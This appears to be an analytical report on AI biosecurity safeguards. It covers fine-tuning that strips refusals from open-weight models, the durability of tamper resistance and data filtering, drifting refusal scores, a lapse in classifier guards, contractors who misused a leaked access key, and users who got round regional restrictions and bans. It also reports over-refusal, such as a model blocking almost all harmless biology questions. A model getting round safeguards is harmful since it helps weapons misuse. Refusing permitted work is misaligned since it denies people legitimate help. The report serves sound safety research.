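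When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in 2026, it published an early draft of a framework for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak counts as severe under the framework only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, or substantially reduces the skill, time or money they need. Under a similar test for biology, a jailbreak that worked on one important question could count as severe, while one that produced many pages of textbook knowledge could count as minor.

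Such a test would be harder to run, because someone has to judge which answers remove real obstacles, and publishing that judgement could help an attacker. A developer could more easily publish both how long testers took to get their first adequate answer and how long they took to get all of them. Readers could then use whichever figure fits their view of how much help an attacker needs.

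## Experiments on modifying open-weight models

Developers can fix a jailbreak of a hosted model once they find it, but they cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. These copies come without classifier guards or monitoring, so their only safeguards are those in the weights, which users can modify.

Refusal training offers little protection for open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a small amount of further training can remove it. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones. The framework was jointly produced by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

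Running and modifying the largest open models takes expertise and expensive hardware, so few people could remove the refusals themselves. But one capable team could do it and publish the modified model, and everyone else would only need to download it. The effect would resemble that of a public universal jailbreak that nobody can patch.

### Claims of durability in 2024

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) suppressed weapons-related knowledge in a model and then trained the model against simulated attempts to restore it. They tested the model against 28 variations of further training and concluded that their method was the first to withstand such rigorous testing. In the published abstract, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps (updates of the weights). Another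 team reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after further training on up to 10,000 examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first repeated each original test five times to account for chance variation between runs. The published results fell within the range they observed, but some runs gave much worse results. In the worst run of each test, the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had protected scored above 60% on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. The original model without the safeguard scored only a little higher than 60%.

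The safeguards also often failed when Qi and colleagues used different software for the same kind of training or slightly altered its settings. With its weights unchanged, an early version of one protected model scored about 25% on the questions in their original format but over 45% in another format, so it had kept much of the knowledge it appeared to have lost.

Averaging the results of such tests can hide these failures. Tamirisa and colleagues' main result was an average over the 28 variations, 20 of which used the same basic approach with different settings. An average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. Qi and colleagues suggest copying the makers of safes, who may certify that a product withstands an expert with a specified set of tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which modifications a safeguard has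 survived, without claiming that it survives modification in general.

Qi and colleagues also found that suppressed knowledge returned after further training on other subjects. That training could not have taught the model the missing facts, so they must still have been in the weights. A later version of the model no longer failed when the question format changed, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions and worse at general tasks.

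The researchers do not dismiss the methods entirely, because even a weak safeguard may raise an attacker's costs or survive the changes that honest users make to a model. They could find these problems only because both teams had published their models, which is one of the benefits of open weights.

### Deep Ignorance

If a model never learns something, it has no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion *parameters*, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed biology documents that might be relevant to biological threats.

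The researchers filtered documents in two stages. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of them, and a small classifier then checked the rest and restored those that seemed harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of documents. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed a lot of harmless scientific material. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

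O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model could not compare the answers. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

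The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training did. Training on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Businesses often adapt open models to their own documents, so they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

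Ten thousand steps is a large improvement, but it is still a small obstacle because the 300 million tokens involved amount to only about 0.06% of the text in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think finding suitable text may be harder, since the stand-in questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and producing truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be.

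Filtering did not help when somebody supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when given the passage. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination the researchers tested withstood both further training and supplied information.

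O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for isolated facts but less so for a long project. Many novices in the Active Site laboratory trial chose the wrong materials even though they could search the internet. A model that interprets and compares documents might help such people without contributing facts of its own.

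The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often increased the models' scores on the real questions, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject or the style of the test.

The experiment used small models that could not hold a conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. It measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot. The models resisted modification for at most 10,000 steps in the researchers' tests, but this is not a guaranteed minimum because other methods might work better than those they tried.

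### Filtering compared with unlearning

Experts now generally rate filtering training data above unlearning for open models. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.) calls careful selection of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. It reports that attempts at tamper-resistant unlearning have "broadly struggled".

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe a persistent gap between developers' claims about unlearning methods and other researchers' results. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when others test the methods, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

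This is probably because a model acquires most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Later training seems to change how the model uses that knowledge more than whether it has it. Casper and colleagues suggest that unlearning might last longer if developers applied it during pretraining.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They filtered it from the training text and also actively suppressed it throughout pretraining. In a one-billion-parameter model, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much further training text as it did after filtering alone. The trade-off between protection and the loss of other abilities also improved as models grew. This is the most promising recent result, but the method's inventors produced it with a small model, and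 similar claims have often failed when others tested them.

Filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, according to Casper and colleagues, but not simpler tendencies such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. It has also been less durable for narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, which a developer can remove, while a general tendency can develop from almost any text. Filtering therefore seems suited to limiting weapons knowledge, if the developer removes text on a broad enough area.

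Filtering could also benefit hosted models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. A stolen copy of the public model would lack the filtered knowledge, unlike a stolen copy of Fable, which shares its weights with Mythos. The developer would still have to protect the complete model.

### Does filtering work better or worse in larger models?

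Larger models might need less training to relearn a subject, or might work out missing facts from related ones, and either would weaken filtering. The best evidence so far on model size is more encouraging about what filtering removes than about how long the effect lasts.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models openly. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The larger the models were, the further those trained without viral proteins fell behind the others on tests involving viruses. On one test of predictions about viral proteins, greater size improved the filtered models only about 36% as much as the unfiltered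 ones, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. Earlier studies of language models with up to 5 billion parameters also found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

But further training restored almost all of the lost ability, and even for the largest protein model this cost only about $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the effects of the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This assumes that someone already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

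The cost of removing the safeguard rose roughly in proportion to model size. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, a 4.6-fold increase, it rose by a factor of roughly three to six on the main test. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written before this study, argues that proportional growth would probably not be enough. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a safeguard that costs a given amount to remove today will cost less to remove next year.

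The post calculates that a safeguard must cost roughly $27,000 to remove today for that cost to stay above $10,000 for three years, if only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The figure rises to about $700,000 if training methods also keep improving at their recent rate. An attacker also never has to spend more than it would cost to train a similar model from scratch, and that cost is falling too. The post concludes that tamper resistance can at best gain time for other defences.

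These figures exclude data and expertise, which may be the larger obstacles, although AI agents that can do machine-learning work are making expertise easier to obtain. But a $10,000 cost is unlikely to deter a group that can pay for a laboratory. Current tamper resistance seems more likely to stop casual users than a funded project.

Better reasoning and searching could weaken filtering even if nobody retrains the model. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filtered model can use a passage supplied in its prompt. A more capable model could find the passage itself, combine several sources and infer what is missing. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge solely from documents that a filter correctly judges harmless. If they can, a filter that works on one generation of models may not remove enough for the next.

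There is a reasonable case that filtering a model's training data would still offer some protection if the model could search for the missing information. Human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do because they know what to look for and which sources to trust. A model that lacks background in a subject might have the same difficulty as an outsider. Casper and colleagues consider this plausible but say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested it directly in large models. Some studies found that filtering was more effective in larger models, but they do not settle the question because they measured what the models had stored rather than what they could look up. The most useful experiment would compare a large filtered model with an unfiltered one on long, realistic tasks, with both able to search.

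### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that cannot make safeguards last can instead argue that its model would not be dangerous without them. OpenAI made this argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, then measured how dangerous it had become.

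The researchers assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and knew how to train models, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals fell to almost zero with little loss of general ability, so the case for the model's safety could not rely on them. They then trained the model to do as well as possible in biology, with access to the web.

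OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons. The modified gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests run with SecureBio, the two performed about equally on average. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

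This inability argument is unusually demanding because it covers the model that other people could create as well as the one OpenAI released. It is much better evidence than the original model's refusal rate. Still, it depends on the judgement about o3, which had already matched a top team of virologists on one test. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High only a month before it released gpt-oss, so the margin was not wide.

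The argument also has to remain true for as long as people keep copies of the model. OpenAI used its best training methods of 2025, but someone may modify gpt-oss years later with better methods, better search tools and help from stronger models.

OpenAI had also tried to reduce the danger by cutting some of the biology data in pretraining by about half, apparently with little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected if the data had been left in. As a consolation, they suggest that an attacker might not gain much by adding the missing data back.

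This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Important facts usually appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them may still learn most of the facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works may depend on how developers do it, and add that companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge. A developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports what the model can no longer do.

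Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release. For most open models, the public record therefore covers how the original version behaves but not what a modified version could do.

### How far open models are behind

Recent estimates put open models months behind hosted ones, so their weak safeguards matter more than they would if the gap were many years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. Its *Open-weight models* also includes a comparison of cyber capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute has made its own comparison.

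| Ability compared | Source | Period | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber | UK AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber | UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not form a single trend, because the two organisations used different tests and models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A gap of a few months can also cover a lot of progress. Epoch AI found that its four-month gap in 2026 was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

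None of these comparisons measured biology separately. In OpenAI's own testing, the modified gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3 came out, which gives a rough indication of the lag in biology. But OpenAI made both models, and other developers may take longer to catch up.

A capability that one developer keeps behind safeguards may therefore soon be available without them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025. If open models followed in biology after 3 to 12 months, one of similar ability would have appeared between October 2025 and July 2026. This estimate is an extrapolation, and OpenAI's decision was a precaution, but it shows how short the UK AI Security Institute's "adaptation buffer" could be, even if the safeguards on hosted models worked perfectly.

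Filtering could lengthen this period for biology alone, if the developers of all the leading open models adopted it and it held.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release reply that a new model should be judged by how much risk it adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and loses the benefits of publishing it. Tse and colleagues list many benefits, including independent safety research, private use on local computers and less concentration of power in a few companies. People defending against cyberattacks can also adapt an open model and run it on their own systems.

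Wallace and colleagues relied partly on this argument. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model they tested in biology, but only slightly, and on most tests some existing open model matched or nearly matched the unmodified version. Because they had not given the competing models the same extra training, they underestimated what those models could do, and so probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The omission made their case for release weaker than it might have been, but it also left the total danger from open models unmeasured.

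As with Beam's "immaterial" addition, the argument is weaker for a series of releases than for a single one. Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the ability already available, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one. After ten releases, the available ability has risen by 63%, although no developer made a large addition. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 models that Anthropic uses in its definition of CB-2, would be a stronger check.

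Judging models by their marginal risk also favours developers who follow close behind others, because they can say that a dangerous ability was already available, which the first developer to release it could not. Much therefore depends on the first release. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best hosted ones, and lighter checks for models well below that level.

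They also argue that developers should set lower capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor its use. How low the thresholds should be depends partly on society's other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders. The framework leaves the size of the difference to judgement, and one of the two organisations behind it publishes leading open models. A developer could follow the framework sincerely and still release a model that another developer would withhold.

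Its most practical recommendation is to delay publishing the weights, since that step is irreversible. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Before publishing the weights, it could still have changed the model or cancelled the release.

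## What happens to safeguards after release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen or weaken the safeguards at any time after release, but the test results it publishes usually describe the model at launch. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* records that Beam refused 64.6% of a set of hazardous biology prompts in November 2026, the second-highest rate among 13 models. A change to the safeguards could make that figure out of date within weeks.

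### Measuring refusals over time

SecureBio wrote the prompts used to test Beam and now runs them regularly on many models. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the test's 542 prompts, and other experts reviewed them in three rounds and sorted them into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---:|---|
| Narrow topics with the highest risk | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity testers |
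| Dual-use research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including some topics close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

Each model gets a refusal score, the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that it refuses, and an answer score, the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. The researchers send each prompt ten times. If the service blocks a prompt, they count that as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models vote on whether the reply contains what the user asked for.

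Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, whose refusal scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. In July 2026 they retested four leading models that they had first tested in May. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) adds results from October and November.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 95% → 95% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
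| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 46% → 74% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67% → 52% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80% → 68% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Stayed at about 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |

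Chance cannot explain the large changes between May and July. Each refusal score is an average of 3,980 replies to identical prompts, so random variation would rarely move it by more than about two points.

Some of these changes are larger than they look as percentages. When Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5% to 80%, the number of hazardous prompts it answered rose from about 46 to about 80. Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 harmless prompts to about 82 in one week.

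Several of the changes seem to come from the service around the model. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals were all in the model's own words, but by July almost all were blocks by the service. SecureBio also attributes the changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to such blocks. A developer can therefore improve a hosted model's safeguards within weeks without retraining it, but can weaken them just as fast. A safety case based on tests at launch would need new measurements to remain valid.

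Most of the other models that SecureBio tracks have been steady so far. The scores cannot show why a safeguard changed or whether the developer intended the change. A lower refusal score may reflect a defensible policy, because more than a third of the hazardous prompts concern research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss.

A drop in one model's score matters less if people can get the same answers elsewhere. The most permissive model that Marshall and colleagues tested answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and consulting five more models produced answers to only nine others. However, the permissive models are mostly older, smaller or open-weight, so their answers may be less useful. Weaker safeguards on a leading model are a greater concern because its advice may be better than any permissive model's.

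### What a refusal score leaves out

Refusal scores do not measure resistance to a determined attack. BioTIER's prompts are single questions in English, with no jailbreak and no follow-up. A model could refuse 99% of them and still answer harmful questions when given a universal jailbreak that took an expert a few hours to find. Red-teaming measures that resistance, but it takes many hours of skilled work, whereas SecureBio can repeat BioTIER every few weeks. Regular testing helps detect changes in a model's refusals, and a large change would be a good reason to red-team the model again.

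BioTIER also does not check whether an answer is correct or useful, so a model that confidently gives bad advice gets the same score as one that gives good advice. Developers could train a model to refuse BioTIER's prompts, although SecureBio has withheld some prompts to detect this.

An average refusal score can also hide a serious gap. The four models with the highest refusal scores all did badly on the same theme, which accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts they answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Marshall and colleagues do not name the theme, for safety reasons.

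A high refusal rate may also mean only that a model refuses too much. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three biology requests with the same framing but different levels of risk. They scored models using Youden's *J*, which for refusals is

*J* = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything has a *J* of 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* of the 19 models, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh for overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at detecting dual-use requests, and it apparently refused harmless requests more often.

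On BioTIER, Opus 5.5's *J* rose from about 0.36 to 0.56 in November, while Grok 4.7's fell from about 0.86 to 0.79, so Grok 4.7 still scored higher after its safeguards had weakened. But *J* gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, and a developer worried about catastrophe would reasonably block many students to stop one attacker. Many of the 144 harmless prompts were also chosen because they are close to the boundary with harmful ones, so Opus 5.5 probably answers a larger share of ordinary biology questions than of these prompts.

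### Eleven months without classifier guards

SecureBio can only test services it can reach. It could not have detected the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's classifier guards, which affected about 133 million exchanges on the contractor platforms, because tests of the public service would have found nothing wrong.

According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the safeguards did not run on about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. The software flag that switched them off also stopped the system from recording suspicious traffic, so nobody reviewing alerts could have noticed the problem. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even a novice attacker of the kind described in CB-1, who could probably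 have got a job as a red-teamer.

After discovering the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything people had typed on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

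This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse. If Sonnet 5 could detect only half of all dangerous conversations, it would have missed all of them about 3% of the time if there had been five, and half the time if there had been one. These figures assume that each conversation was equally easy to detect, but a careful attacker would try to look harmless.

The check was weaker for red-teaming transcripts, where a malicious contractor could most easily have hidden. Staff read only about 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts, or 8%. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two thirds of the time.

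Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it had not considered these platforms in its February risk report, and has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that other faults of this kind exist. That seems right, since its routine checks had covered the public service and two cloud platforms but missed this one for almost a year.

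A fault like this cannot remove a capability limit, because it leaves the models' weights unchanged. This fault gave contractors access only to abilities that the guards normally kept from users, mainly help with known weapons. It did not affect the capability limits Anthropic was relying on for novel weapons. Gaps in a model's knowledge that a developer creates by filtering training data would also remain after such a fault.

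A separate incident on the same platforms exposed a stronger model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any model weights.

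### Five cases of concerning research

Investigators can sometimes find misuse that safeguards did not stop. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which people used the company's models for biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind.

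In all five cases, people had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, often through resellers. The safeguards' effects varied widely between cases.

| Case | What Anthropic detected | What the guards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for help with a funding application, which led investigators to a platform serving dozens of researchers | Blocked every exchange connected with the original request |
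| 2 | A researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks | Confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 3 | A reseller with more than a dozen customers, one of whom used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire funding application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| 4 and 5 | Two researchers using Claude for computational work in state-supported programmes | Left the work largely unimpeded |

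ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked attempts to misuse its AI for weapons development, but in three of the five cases its classifiers allowed most or all of the work. Anthropic stopped these users by banning their accounts. It says the classifiers worked as designed in two of these three cases, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were doing expert research on novel compounds with possible medical uses.

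Nobody outside the projects knows what they were for. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The same research could have contributed to treatments or to weapons. Investigators were suspicious of details such as a link to a military institute in the first case and instructions to keep parts of a progress report vague in the fifth, but secrecy can have innocent reasons, including commercial ones. The researchers may not have known the full purpose either. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

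Anthropic says that tests clearly placed its models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models. The judgement about the 2025 models concerns experts, so it is compatible with the company's decision that year to protect Opus 4 against misuse by novices. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

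In the second case, safeguards and capability limits worked together. Safeguards on stronger models left the researcher with two weak ones, and Anthropic estimates that the weak models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. This is the company's own estimate, but it fits the models' modest test results. The protection will last only while the least protected models remain weak, and Haiku 4.5 had already come close to Anthropic's threshold in one planning exercise.

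The third case is less reassuring. Opus 5, which by August was the fallback for Fable 5's blocked biology requests, produced the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan of a complete funding application. An application is far from a finished experiment, and no reviewer's assessment of its quality is reported. Still, the fallback model can evidently do a substantial amount of expert planning.

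Bans did not keep everyone out either. In the first case, the operator regained access within days. The platform's developer then arranged for biology requests that Claude would refuse to go to other companies' more permissive models. BioTIER had studied similar behaviour by comparing permissive models, but here it was part of a working service. Anthropic had shared its findings with the other affected companies and governments, which is probably more useful than a ban by one company.

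### Pressure from legitimate scientists

When a safeguard blocks harmless work, scientists complain to the developer, but people whose harmful requests succeed seldom report it. Complaints therefore tend to create constant pressure to loosen safeguards, even if the developer cares equally about both kinds of error.

Fable 5 was an extreme case because Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. Anthropic says that developing a more precise guard first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, including for people in every other field.

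The August 2026 update to the guard cut blocked biology requests by about 85%, mainly helping clinicians and people asking about health or studying biology. Professional researchers gained much less, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Developers can loosen a guard without making it worse at stopping dangerous requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new guard would still generally catch harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement gives no figure for how many harmful requests the guard missed before and after the change. SecureBio's results for Opus 5.5, which has safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's, provide some outside evidence. The model began answering many more harmless prompts and continued to refuse about 99% of hazardous ones.

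Those results cover only direct questions. The original guard's wide safety margin covered many requests that were almost certainly harmless, and a disguised request is written to look like one of them. Narrowing the margin may weaken the guard against disguised requests without affecting its refusal score. To find out, Anthropic would have to repeat its red-teaming on the new version and publish the results alongside the reduction in false alarms.

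Vetted access could relieve some of this pressure. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biology and chemistry researchers will be limited to its Opus models for now. The company is working with the US government on a programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants. After examining the five cases, Anthropic concluded that such programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot reliably tell what a skilled user intends.

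The cases support the claim that classifiers are not enough, but they give less support to the idea that vetting would solve the problem. Checks can establish who someone is and where they work, but at least one of the researchers worked at a credible institution. Marshall and colleagues warn that approved users may share their credentials and that verifying intent is harder than verifying identity. Vetting would exclude people who cannot name a real institution and make everyone else easier to trace. But a scientist with a harmful purpose could still be approved and gain access to a stronger model than before.

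### What monitoring can miss

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such research is. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential.

Investigators can't estimate the true number of misuse attempts without knowing what share they detect. Ten cases found in a year would imply about 20 attempts at a detection rate of 50%, or 200 at 5%. If they find 20 cases the following year, misuse may have doubled, or their methods may have improved. A developer could estimate its detection rate by having testers imitate different kinds of misuse without warning the investigators, though the estimate would cover only the methods the testers thought of.

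Monitoring also requires records. The offline classifiers in Anthropic's plan for its stronger safeguards could not help on the contractor platforms while the system was not recording suspicious traffic. In the first of the five cases, the platform used a service that did not retain users' data, which hid the content of their requests. Many honest customers also want that kind of privacy, so a developer that abolished it would make its service worse for them.

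Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. If better safeguards on hosted models lead people to switch to open-weight ones, detected misuse could fall while total misuse stays the same. A developer's records also don't cover what happened in a laboratory afterwards, so a detected conversation is weak evidence of how much the model helped.

Outsiders know still less, because they see only what companies decide to disclose. GovAI found limited visibility into how developers monitor biological risks, pass concerns to senior staff and respond to them. It recommends that developers establish formal processes for monitoring and reporting incidents under the EU AI Act. Regular reports would let regulators compare companies, provided that each company also described how thoroughly it had looked for incidents, since a company might report more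 of them only because it investigates better.
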